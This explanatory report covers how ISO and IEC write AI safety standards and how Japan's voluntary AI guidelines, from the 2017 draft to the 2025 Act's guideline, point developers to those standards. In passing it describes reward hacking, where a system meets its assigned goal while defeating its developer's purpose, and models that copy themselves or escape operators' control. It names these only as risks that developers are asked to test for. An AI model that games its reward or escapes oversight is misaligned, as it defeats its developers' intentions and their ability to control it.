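# International Standards on AI Safety That Developers Are Encouraged to Follow

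## What international standards are and who writes them

International standards on AI safety are documents that set out how organisations should manage, test and build AI systems so that the systems do not harm people. Most come from two bodies in Geneva: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers nearly every branch of industry, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Developers follow the standards by choice, but governments encourage them to. Japan's government was already doing so in 2017, when it drafted guidelines for AI research and development.

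### Voluntary documents, binding words

ISO describes an International Standard as a text that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A standard can cover a product, a test method or the way a company runs itself, as with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary because neither organisation has authority over companies. ISO does not certify anyone; independent certification bodies do that. A standard becomes binding on a developer when someone with power over that developer requires it, such as a customer writing it into a contract or a legislature referring to it in a law (the EU does this through what it calls harmonised standards). Regulators have a reason to consider international texts before drafting their own. As ISO/IEC (2026) note in Part 1 of the Directives, their common rulebook, the World Trade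 Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives International Standards a special status.

International standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German occupational safety body KAN, explain that a "shall" is binding and allows no deviation, while a "should" recommends one possibility among several. A drafting guide that ANSI, the US member of ISO, provides to committee participants adds "may" for permission.

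A standard can be voluntary and still contain a binding "shall", because the word binds only those who choose to claim conformity or are obliged to by a contract or law. Suppose a standard contained the sentence "The organization shall keep a log of every human override." A developer with no such log could not claim conformity. If the sentence used "should" instead, the same developer could claim conformity, though an auditor might well ask why the log was missing. Searching a document for "shall" is a quick way to find out how much it requires.

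### Four kinds of document

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document under similar numbers, and what a developer can honestly claim depends on the kind. The title identifies it. ISO/IEC 42005, with no extra letters before the number, is an International Standard, while the "TS" in ISO/IEC TS 6254 marks a Technical Specification.

An *International Standard* has passed a vote open to every national member. If it contains requirements, a developer can claim to conform to it and have an outside body check the claim. Some International Standards offer only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of an AI system on people and society. A developer that uses ISO/IEC 42005 can say only that it followed the guidance.

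A *Technical Specification* (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or one that a committee could not agree on in time. It may contain requirements, and developers can claim conformity to them. Only the committee's participating members vote on a TS, so it reflects narrower agreement than an International Standard does. ISO/IEC also allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided none conflicts with an existing International Standard. A developer can therefore conform to a TS even though the field may not have settled on its approach.

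A *Publicly Available Specification* (PAS) is meant to meet an urgent market need. A committee can write one quickly or adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. It too may contain requirements. After six years at most, ISO either converts it into an International Standard or withdraws it, so a claim of conformity to a PAS should include a date.

A *Technical Report* (TR) provides information, such as survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. A developer can say that it took a report into account, for example ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, but a certificate of compliance would be meaningless because a Technical Report sets no requirements.

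### Following a document to publication

Drafts circulate for years before publication, and companies and consultants often cite them as though they were finished. ISO's public catalogue marks each draft's progress with a four-digit code. The first two digits give the stage, and the last two give the position within it. ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* uses the same pattern for the last two digits in every stage: 00 for registration, 20 for the start of the main action, 60 for its completion, and a number in the nineties for the decision, where 98 means abandon and 99 means proceed.

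ISO/IEC 42005 makes a convenient example. According to the committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the AI subcommittee agreed in April 2022 to launch a ballot on a new project called "AI system impact assessment". While members vote on such a proposal the code is 10.20, and once they approve it the code becomes 10.99. The text then passes through these stages, with the periods that the 2026 Directives set:

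| Stage | Document | What happens | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | Committee members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| 20 Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Experts in a working group write the text | No fixed period |
| 30 Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies comment on the technical content | 8 to 16 weeks |
| 40 Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
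| 50 Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies vote; no technical changes | 6 weeks |
| 60 Publication | International Standard | ISO corrects errors and publishes; 60.60 means published | Within 6 weeks |

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025, about three years after the decision to hold the first ballot. Some documents skip a step. A committee chair can omit the committee draft if the experts already agree, and a draft international standard (DIS) that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication.

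The Draft International Standard (DIS) is the most useful draft for developers planning ahead. It is the last version whose technical content members can still change, and most disagreements have been settled by then. A claim of conformity to a DIS can still go out of date when the final text is published.

The codes continue after publication, with stage 90 for review and stage 95 for withdrawal. ISO's *Harmonized Stage Code system (Edition 2)* (1999), a guide to these codes, has itself been withdrawn. Its catalogue entry shows that members approved the draft in November 1998, the final text arrived in February 1999, and publication followed in July. The entry is now coded 95.99, which means withdrawn. Anyone checking a supplier's claim should look for 95.99 as well as 60.60.

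Deadlines have recently become stricter. In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) announced that a single set of rules for ISO and IEC would take effect on 5 October 2026. A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months will be cancelled automatically, although an International Standard can receive one extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42005 would not have been cancelled under these rules. But the limit matters to a developer who plans compliance around a draft, because the draft can now be cancelled on a known date.

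### The committees

More than one committee writes AI safety standards. General work on AI belongs to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC technical committee for information technology. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its job is to lead the joint committee's AI programme and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that deal with applications of AI.

Those other committees were writing safety standards long before SC 42 existed, and they still maintain the ones that matter most where a machine can injure someone. IEC's subcommittee 65A is responsible for IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. At ISO, subcommittee 32 of technical committee 22 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, technical committee 299 covers robots, and technical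 committee 199 covers the safety of machinery. ISO lists all of these as liaison committees of SC 42, which gives them access to SC 42's documents. SC 42 works more closely with subcommittee 65A, through a joint working group on functional safety and AI systems.

SC 42 has grown quickly. As of September 2025, it had 40 published documents, 61 active projects (17 of them added in the previous year) and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025). The published total has probably risen since, because ISO credits the committee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

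### Countries, votes and guests

The voting members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as ANSI for the United States, JISC for Japan, SAC for China and BSI for the United Kingdom. Companies have no vote. A company that wants to shape a standard normally goes through its national body, which brings interested local parties together in a mirror committee, settles a national position and nominates experts to the working groups. Those experts act in a personal capacity and do not speak for their country.

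Each national body chooses how involved to be in each committee. Participating members (P-members) must vote and contribute to meetings, while observing members (O-members) receive documents and may comment. In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members, and about a third of its member countries were developing countries. Every national body may vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts, whatever its status in the committee.

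Each country has one vote, regardless of its size or how many AI companies it has. An enquiry draft or final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. If all 49 P-members of SC 42 voted and no other country did, 13 negative votes would be enough to block a draft.

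Before voting, a committee seeks consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair judges whether consensus exists. An objector has a right to be heard and to appeal, but cannot veto.

Organisations that are not national bodies can join as liaisons. Category A liaisons attend committee meetings, comment, appoint experts and may propose new projects, while category C liaisons work inside a single working group. Neither category can vote. SC 42's 26 category A liaisons include the OECD, the European Commission, the engineering association IEEE, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI. One project now in SC 42's programme began as a proposal from the OECD.

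### Who leads the drafting

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 are foundational, on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 concern particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

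The number comes from the regulator and was reported by state media. It comes without a list of titles, and it is not broken down by organisation (ISO, IEC or others) or by whether a standard is published or still a draft. It therefore cannot be used to calculate China's share of SC 42's work. SC 42's entire programme totalled 101 documents and projects a year earlier.

SC 42's own lists of officers show a more mixed leadership. In 2025 the chair and the committee manager were American. Irish convenors led two of the five main working groups (foundational standards and trustworthiness), and the other three had an American, a Japanese and a Chinese convenor, the last for computational approaches. An Italian convenor led the joint group on functional safety. In October 2020, the committee reappointed editors for eleven projects, of which four had British editors and one had a Chinese editor.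 China's influence has very likely grown since then, and most of its 78 standards are in industrial sectors that SC 42 is not responsible for.

A country that leads a project gains real influence over the standard, mainly through the first draft. Whoever proposes a project nominates its leader and is expected to bring a working draft, or at least an outline, and people who comment on a text tend to stay within its structure. The leader also calls the meetings and usually runs the discussion. This influence goes to countries willing to pay for the staff time.

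A country that leads a standard's development still has only one vote. The committee, not the proposing country, appoints the project leader, who must set aside any national position. The committee must respond to every comment it receives, and the draft still needs the required majorities to pass. ISO and IEC own the copyright in the published standard, and nobody has to use it. The number of standards a country has led is therefore a better measure of its effort and initiative than of its control.

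### Three meanings of "AI safety"

The committees, and the governments that cite them, use "safety" for at least three different things.

The oldest meaning of safety is protection from physical injury, such as when a car fails to brake or a robot arm strikes a worker. The committees for functional safety, vehicles, robots and machinery have worked on this for decades, and their standards contain some of the most exact requirements an AI developer will encounter.

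Safety can also mean protecting people's rights and interests. A model that unfairly rejects loan applicants harms them without physically injuring them. Much of SC 42's work concerns this kind of safety, including its documents on unwanted bias, explainability and impact assessment. ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief by staff of its central secretariat, has the same emphasis. Its examples of the serious harms that careless governance could cause are harm to consumers, deeper inequality and threats to human rights, including privacy. The brief does not represent a consensus of ISO's members, but it is a fair guide to how the organisation presents its work to governments.

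The newest meaning of AI safety is preventing severe harm from very capable models, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that acts outside its operators' control. Standards bodies have done the least work on this. In 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed AI incident reporting and the risks of generative AI among its new areas, and both could become relevant. Its plan includes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, only as a "potential" topic for one working group at least five years ahead, which means 2030 at the earliest. Developers of very capable models can still use methods from the existing standards, but they are unlikely to find a threshold there at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

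## What Japan asks developers to do with international standards

Japan's first national guidance for AI developers treated safety as protection from physical injury. An advisory body published it in July 2017, nine months before SC 42 first met, so a developer looking for international safety standards would mostly have found ones for machinery, robots, vehicles and control systems. The government has since issued several more voluntary documents, which cover many more kinds of harm. But the only standard its 2025 guideline gives as an example is about how a company manages its AI work, and it contains nothing on how to prevent a machine from injuring someone.

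### The 2017 draft

In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7 information and communications ministers and proposed principles for AI development. The ministers agreed to keep discussing them with the OECD and other international organisations. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) then brought together professors and executives from companies including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Google and Microsoft to prepare a fuller text. The result was the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017).

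The draft has nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. It applies to systems that can connect to a network and whose software can change its own outputs or programs while in use, for example by learning. It does not cover work inside a closed laboratory or a secure test environment.

The safety principle concerns harm to the life, body or property of users and third parties "through actuators or other devices". An actuator, such as the motor in a robot arm, turns a signal into movement. The principle clearly covers a car that fails to brake, but probably not a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

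The conference encouraged developers to "refer to relevant international standards" and to make three efforts:

1. *Verification and validation in advance.* Developers should assess and reduce safety risks before release. The conference used verification to mean a check of formal consistency and validation to mean a check that the system is sound in substance. Suppose a delivery robot's specification allows it two metres to stop. If it stops within two metres it passes verification, but it fails validation if two metres is too far on a crowded pavement.
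2. *Intrinsic and functional safety.* Intrinsic safety means shrinking the hazard itself, such as the kinetic energy of an actuator. Functional safety means adding a control device that reduces the risk, such as automatic braking. The conference wanted developers to work on both throughout development, as far as the technology allows.
3. *Explaining the design intent.* Where a system makes judgments about the safety of people or property, developers should tell users and others what the designers intended and why. The conference's example is a robot that has to prioritise what to protect in an accident.

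The draft also asks developers to bear in mind that a learning system may change after release. This complicates the first effort, because a test done in advance describes the system only as it was when tested. The draft gives no method for dealing with this problem.

The conference also did not name any safety standard by number. It pointed to specific OECD guidelines for security and privacy, but a robot maker had to work out alone which safety standards were relevant.

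Under the draft's principle of collaboration, which is about making AI systems work with one another, the conference also asked developers to make efforts to build systems "conforming to international standards, if any". These were presumably technical standards for connecting systems, since the neighbouring items concern data formats, interfaces and patents. The wording is stronger than in the safety principle, because a developer can refer to a standard without conforming to it.

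The controllability principle is the part of the draft closest to current concerns about very capable models. The conference asked developers to check in advance for reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal but defeats the developer's purpose. It suggested experiments in a closed environment and asked developers to consider whether people or other trustworthy AI systems could effectively monitor the system and shut it down.

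The conference wrote that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat the guidelines as a step towards regulation while the technology was still developing. It called them "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law" and warned against placing an excessive burden on developers. It also expected standards bodies to publish recommended models that conformed to the guidelines, as Japan was hoping to influence international standards as well as follow them.

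### One set of guidelines for business

In March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The principles are much more general than the 2017 draft, and later Japanese guidance treats them as its foundation. MIC followed with more detailed guidelines on the use of AI in August 2019, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published version 1.1 of its AI governance guidelines in January 2022, according to a timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by METI official Iino (2024).

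By then a company had three overlapping sets of guidelines from two ministries. MIC and METI merged them in April 2024 (MIC and METI, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"*, 2024) and have revised the merged text every year since. The current edition, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (MIC and METI, 2026), dates from 31 March 2026 and covers AI agents and "physical AI", meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act on them without human intervention. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that a handbook and a chatbot to help companies use the guidelines are under consideration.

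The guidelines address three groups. Developers build and train models, providers put them into products and services, and business users use those products and services in their work. A company can belong to more than one group. If a firm trains a model to sort job applications, sells it as a service and uses it to hire its own staff, it belongs to all three.

Every group has the same ten principles, plus some extra points specific to that group. The ministries ask companies to match their effort to the risk, because too little protection could harm people and too much could discourage useful AI.

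### How the safety principle changed

Safety is still one of the principles, but it now means something much broader.

| | 2017 draft | Version 1.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Developers | Developers, providers and business users |
| What needs protection | Life, body and property | Life, body, mind and property, and the environment |
| How the harm arises | Through actuators or other devices | By any route |
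| Main measures | Verification and validation; intrinsic and functional safety; explaining design intent | Reliability, robustness, controllability and risk analysis; emergency plans; proper use; proper training data |
| International standards | Developers should refer to them | No mention in the safety principle |

In the 2026 measures, a reliable system does what its requirements call for, including giving accurate outputs. A robust system maintains its performance in varied conditions and does not make gross errors when it encounters something irrelevant. Controllability means that people can monitor the system and intervene, to a degree that depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm. After analysing the risks, a company can avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept each one.

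The change extends safety to harms that the 2017 text left out, such as a chatbot damaging a user's mental health or a model's errors causing financial loss. But the new text is less specific for companies that make machines. The 2017 draft specified reducing the energy in moving parts and adding devices such as automatic brakes, whereas the 2026 principle leaves the choice of measures to the company.

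Neither the safety principle nor the part of the guidelines written for developers uses the terms "functional safety" or "intrinsic safety". The guidelines do cover physical danger. The ministries say, for example, that developers should set requirements for limiting risks such as the loss of control of a connected robot. But they suggest "guardrail technologies" for this and do not refer to the engineering standards that robot makers have used for decades.

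The meaning of "actuator" has changed in a similar way. MIC's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025) uses the word for any device that outputs images, sound, text or predictions, as well as for motors and engines. The current Japanese appendix, MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), keeps that definition. Under this definition, a screen showing a chatbot's answer is an actuator, so the word no longer distinguishes devices that pose a physical danger.

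The most likely explanation is that the ministries expect existing rules to cover machines. In one fictional case in the 2026 appendix, a carmaker's AI team develops the route-planning model for a self-driving system, while its vehicle division handles certification and safety standards. Experts at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) reasoned similarly about their guidelines on machine learning quality. AIST (2023) explained that they had assumed society would expect companies to rely on conventional standards for serious incidents, whether or not a product used machine learning.

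That division of labour is sensible for a carmaker with a vehicle safety department. But a software company building its first robot may have no such department, and it will not learn from the safety principle that the standards exist.

### Which ISO documents the guidelines name

The ministries name ISO and IEC documents elsewhere, mostly for other purposes. The main text quotes ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, for its definitions of an AI system, a model and an agent. The ministries also cite SC 42's definition of transparency, among others, but use the word broadly for matters of information disclosure. ISO/IEC 29100, a privacy framework, appears in a note on the international principles that businesses "are expected to follow". This expectation, which concerns personal data, is the clearest that the main text attaches to any one ISO document.

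A company would look in the appendix for practical methods. It cites ISO/IEC TR 24030 as a collection of AI use cases, which sets no requirements because it is a Technical Report. The appendix also compares the guidelines with ten outside documents. MIC (2026) lists one of these as coming from ISO, its guidelines for privacy impact assessment. The others come from bodies such as the OECD, the EU, UNESCO and the US standards institute NIST. The advice on governance also uses material from ISO, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026).

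A company does not have to do everything in the appendix. MIC describes the measures there as examples and expects companies to work out which ones they need. An auditor who finds that a company has skipped one should therefore ask why before counting the omission as a failure.

The 2017 draft's instruction to conform to international standards, the firmer of its two calls, also has a successor. The innovation principle, which covers connections between AI systems, now includes the line "When there are standard specifications, comply with them." The safety principle no longer includes the call to consult safety standards.

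### The 2025 Act and its guideline

Japan promulgated its AI Act in June 2025, and the Act took full effect that September. It works very differently from the EU's AI Act. Its main purpose, as its full title suggests, is to promote the research, development and use of AI. It gives responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions, businesses and citizens.

Article 13 is the basis for a national guideline on developing and using AI appropriately, in line with international norms. The government's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. The guideline brings back a general call for international standards. It says that businesses that develop or provide AI products and services should use international norms, international standards and Japan's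 own guidelines. It lists the Hiroshima Process documents as examples of norms and gives one example of a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies an AI management system.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes up again in a note on governance, where the headquarters suggests that a company can control its AI risks and meet its social and ethical responsibilities by running a management system based on international standards and taking part in the Hiroshima reporting framework. It adds that a company that discloses this work can expect to raise its corporate value and gain a competitive advantage. The argument is addressed to managers, and ISO/IEC 42001 suits it well because an outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, and the company can then show the certificate to customers.

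The request is still broader than the example, because the headquarters asked for the use of "international standards" in general. A company that makes surgical robots would be reading the guideline very narrowly if it followed only a management system standard.

The guideline defines safety as broadly as the ministries do, covering harm to life, body and property. A note extends this to people's freedom and honour, which deepfakes can damage. Under the guideline, businesses should deal with criminal misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, false or biased outputs, and malfunctions. The headquarters also considers it desirable to combine internal testing with independent external testing.

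The guideline counts overseas companies as business operators, so it applies to an American laboratory that sells access to a model in Japan. It also covers research institutions when they supply their AI to others, while allowing for the autonomy of university researchers.

The headquarters deliberately did not set a single definition or standard of what is appropriate. Each organisation should respond at a level that suits its size, its position, the risks of its AI and the knowledge available at the time. The English translation uses the word "shall" in places, such as the request that operators prepare plans for system failures, but the word does not have its ISO meaning here. The whole document is voluntary and has no procedure for claiming conformity.

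### What happens to a developer who ignores all this

A developer that ignores the guideline usually faces no immediate consequence. The Act sets no fines for doing so, and it does not require developers to get a certificate before releasing a model. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which the misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and it can respond with guidance and advice.

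The consequences that MIC and METI describe are commercial. A company may lose business opportunities and find it hard to maintain its value if society judges its efforts inappropriate or insufficient. The government also took the AI Guidelines for Business into account when it drafted its own guideline for buying and using generative AI. A supplier that has ignored the business guidelines may therefore face questions about this when it bids for government work.

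Ordinary law also applies, whether or not a developer follows the guidelines. A developer that mishandles personal data breaks the data protection act, and a person injured by a product can sue. A fact sheet by Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, lists a draft government guide on how civil liability applies to the use of AI. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless could well look to published standards for what careful developers normally do, though whether the developer followed them would not necessarily decide the case.

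### The Hiroshima Process

As G7 president in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on international rules for generative AI. That October, the G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. MIC and METI reproduce all eleven items of the code in their guidelines and encourage developers of these systems to refer to it.

Under the code's tenth item, organisations should help develop technical standards and, "where appropriate", use them. The code mentions standards for testing methods, cybersecurity policies, public reporting, and watermarking and other ways to show where content came from. A developer can contribute by sending experts to help write new standards.

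The second way is important for the most severe risks. Under the code's first item, developers should test for risks that hardly appear in the 2017 draft, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Few international standards cover these subjects, so for now a developer would have to rely on its own methods or those of other laboratories and institutes.

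The G7 agreed on a reporting framework for the code in December 2024, and the framework has operated since February 2025 with the OECD's cooperation. Organisations check their own practices against the code and submit answers, which the OECD publishes. In December 2025 the headquarters counted 24 organisations that had done so, and by March 2026 MIC and METI counted 25, nine of them Japanese.

The number of reports is growing slowly, with one added in about three months. Governments have been more willing to sign up, and 60 countries and regions had joined a group of supporters by the end of 2025. Joining that group requires very little of a government, whereas a company that files a report has to describe its practices where customers and competitors can read about them.

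Organisations that took part told the Japanese government that the exercise helped their teams coordinate, let them compare their governance with international standards, and made it clearer who was responsible for what and where the money for managing risk was going. These benefits are plausible and a good reason for a company to take part, but they are self-reported and concern internal organisation, so they give outsiders little evidence about whether the models became safer. Customers and journalists can still use a published report to check later whether the company did what it described.

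### How an ISO text becomes a Japanese standard

ISO publishes its standards in English and often in French, so Japan turns many of them into Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS) that Japanese engineers and courts can use more easily. A committee of experts translates the international text and checks whether it needs changes for use in Japan. The responsible minister then establishes the standard, normally after review by JISC, the committee that also represents Japan in ISO and IEC. The Japanese standard may be identical to the original or differ from it in places that are marked.

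The letter after "JIS" gives the field, with X for information processing and Q for management systems, and the number is usually the same as in the international standard. ISO/IEC 22989:2022 became JIS X 22989:2023, and MIC and METI quote the Japanese version when they define an AI system. If ISO revises its text, the JIS doesn't change until Japan revises it too, so a contract that cites a JIS should include the edition year.

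A March 2026 table by AIQM Initiative (2026), an AI quality group at AIST, gives an idea of which international standards Japan has adopted. It pairs ISO/IEC 42001 with JIS Q 42001, and ISO/IEC 38507, on how an organisation's leaders govern AI, with JIS Q 38507. For several others it gives only the ISO number, including ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment. Adoption as a JIS makes a standard easier to read, teach and write into a Japanese contract, but does not make it compulsory.

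### What the AI Safety Institute adds

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The institute studies how to evaluate AI safety and drafts guidance. It has published a guide to the aspects of safety evaluators should examine, released a software tool for running evaluations, and mapped Japan's AI guidelines for business to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. A developer that already follows the NIST framework can use the mapping to see how much of the Japanese guidelines its work covers.

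These publications are not international standards, but some of the work could be included in one. A presentation by AIST (2025) describes a plan to draft criteria and guidance on AI safety and get businesses to use them, while taking part in standardisation at ISO and IEC. In its 2023 answers, AIST reported that international standards groups had already accepted proposals based on its machine learning guidelines.

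The institute's fact sheet lists ISO/IEC 42001 under private-sector guidelines, next to documents by industry associations. This fairly describes the standard's legal position, since the Article 13 guideline does not make it a government rule.

### Is the voluntary approach a good one?

MIC and METI set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. They give three reasons for this approach. Japan's population is shrinking and ageing, and the country wants AI to make up for the shortage of workers. Laws take time to write and bring into force, while AI changes quickly. Detailed obligations might also discourage innovation.

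The point about speed has some support, since the ministries have revised their guidelines twice in two years, while an international standard often takes about three years to write. Under a voluntary system, the ministries can also ask for things that a law could hardly demand yet, such as help writing standards for risks that nobody knows how to measure. The system also suits small companies, which can begin with the measures that matter most for their product.

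International standards also help exporters, since the same standard can be useful in more than one country, but this advantage has limits. In 2023, an expert named Sugimura said in AIST's answers that a Japanese company would not satisfy the EU's AI Act by following ISO standards, because the EU might choose other standards and the EU and Japan had no arrangement to recognise each other's certificates.

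However, the pressure is weakest on the companies that most need it. A famous company has a reputation to protect, and a large customer can insist on a certificate. Public opinion matters much less to a little-known supplier whose model is built into another company's product. Reckless companies are also the least likely to volunteer, and the 25 reports to the OECD come from organisations that were willing to be examined.

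The requests are also hard to check because the headquarters declined to define what is appropriate. An inspector can establish whether a company conforms to a standard, but not whether it has "referred to" or "utilized" standards to a suitable degree. A company that merely bought and read ISO/IEC 42001 could claim to have used an international standard, and it would be hard to prove wrong.

The argument that technology moves too fast for detailed law is strongest for general-purpose models, where the methods are new and such a law might be out of date within a year. It is much weaker for machines, because functional safety standards were already well established in 2017. Rapid change is a reason to be careful about how those standards apply to learned software, but it hardly explains why the safety principle no longer mentions them. The ministries could fix this without a new law by naming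 the standards in the next annual revision.

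## Choosing the standards that apply to a system

Japan's guidelines leave most of the choice of standards to the developer. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed more than 40 published SC 42 documents and about 50 projects under way, not counting those of the committees for robots, vehicles, machinery and information security. Most of these documents are irrelevant to a given product, but a developer can find the relevant ones by asking five questions in order.

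### Five questions

1. *Can the system injure someone?* This includes anything that moves, heats or cuts, and any software that gives commands to such a machine. If the answer is yes, the developer should start with the safety standards for that type of machine, before opening any AI standard. These standards affect the physical design, so it is expensive to discover them late. If the answer is no, the developer can skip the second question.

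2. *Is AI part of a safety function?* A safety function is an action that brings the machine to a safe state, such as braking. One way to find out is to suppose that the model makes its worst possible mistake while everything else works. If somebody could then get hurt, the model is probably part of a safety function. The German standards body's project entry for ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, separates this case from two others: a conventional safety function that guards a system containing AI, and AI that engineers use as a tool to design or check a safety function.

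3. *Does a sector standard exist?* A standard for one industry usually fits a product better than a general one, and it may have its own rules for claiming conformity. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, is an example. ISO (2024) gave it a chapter of conformity requirements and a section on how to apply ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars. A carmaker that looked only at SC 42's list would miss both.

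4. *Is the product built on a general-purpose model?* A company that buys in a language model normally can't inspect the training data or repeat the training. Standards on data quality are then mostly the supplier's job. The buyer needs information from the supplier and its own tests of the finished product.

5. *Does a customer or a law name a standard?* This question comes last because the answer can only lengthen the list. A contract that names ISO/IEC 42001 does not release a robot maker from the machinery standards. The named standard may still have to be done first, since somebody is waiting for it. The developer should copy down its exact number, part and year.

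The guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk and in ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing a system's impact on people is useful whatever the answers are.

### Which documents match which principle

The table below lists the closest documents for each of Japan's principles. Controllability has its own row, although MIC and METI now place it under safety. The SC 42 statuses come from the June 2026 catalogue. Numbers and publication dates missing from the catalogue come mainly from two British lists, BSI's *ART/1* and a database by the AI Standards Hub.

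| Principle | Document | Kind | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (**no published requirements for AI**) | ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | Technical Report | Published January 2024 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, same subject | Technical Specification, requirements | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| | ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | International Standard, guidance | Published 2023 |
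| Controllability | ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Technical Specification | Published April 2024 |
| | ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | International Standard, guidance | Final draft, June 2026 |
| Fairness | ISO/IEC TS 12791, treating unwanted bias | Technical Specification | Published |
| | ISO/IEC TR 24027, bias in AI systems | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
| Privacy (**no published requirements for AI**) | ISO/IEC 27701, privacy management | International Standard, requirements for organisations | Published; not specific to AI |
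| | ISO/IEC 29100, privacy framework | International Standard | Published; not specific to AI |
| | ISO/IEC TS 25569, removing identities from training data | Technical Specification, guidance | Preparatory stage, June 2026 |
| Security (**no published requirements for AI**) | ISO/IEC 27001, information security management | International Standard, requirements for organisations | Published; not specific to AI |
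| | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Technical Specification | Preparatory stage, June 2026 |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792, types of information to disclose | International Standard | Published |
| | ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Technical Specification | Published September 2025 |
| | ISO/IEC 24970, logging | International Standard, requirements | Final draft, June 2026 |
| Accountability | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | International Standard, requirements for organisations | Published 2023 |
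| | ISO/IEC 38507, governance by an organisation's leaders | International Standard, guidance | Published 2022 |
| | ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | International Standard, guidance | Published May 2025 |

The gaps in privacy and security are less serious than the gap in safety. General privacy and security standards still apply to a company that uses AI, though they provide little guidance on problems specific to models, such as poisoned training data. The established functional safety standards, however, were designed for software that engineers wrote and can inspect.

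For controllability and fairness, Technical Specifications are the documents most likely to contain requirements. A developer should search them for "shall" before planning a claim of conformity. Logging appears under transparency because the ministries put it there. They ask companies to keep records of training, inference and the reasons for a model's decisions so that others can check them later.

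Some entries will have changed since June. ISO/IEC 24970 and ISO/IEC 42105 had both reached the final draft stage, the last vote before publication, so either may now be out. ISO/IEC TR 42106, a Technical Report on benchmarking that is not in the table, was awaiting publication in June and was on sale on 20 July (ISO/IEC, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, 2026). Europe is also working on human oversight, the subject of ISO/IEC 42105. The ISO/IEC document will contain only guidance, whereas CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft with requirements. BSI opened that draft for comment on 30 July (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

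A national catalogue may list a standard as withdrawn when only the national edition has been replaced, so the ISO catalogue is the place to check whether the international standard is still in force. For example, BSI lists its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as withdrawn from 25 March 2026, but the international standard is still in force. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) records its adoption as a European standard on 18 March, and BSI presumably replaced its own edition with the European one a week later. The same thing happened to ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024.

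### The crosswalk with the American framework

Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST produced two crosswalks, tables that match passages in the business guidelines to passages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. According to Japan AISI (2024), the purpose was to confirm how the two texts relate. The first crosswalk came out eleven days after the guidelines and the second on 18 September 2024 (Japan AISI, 2025).

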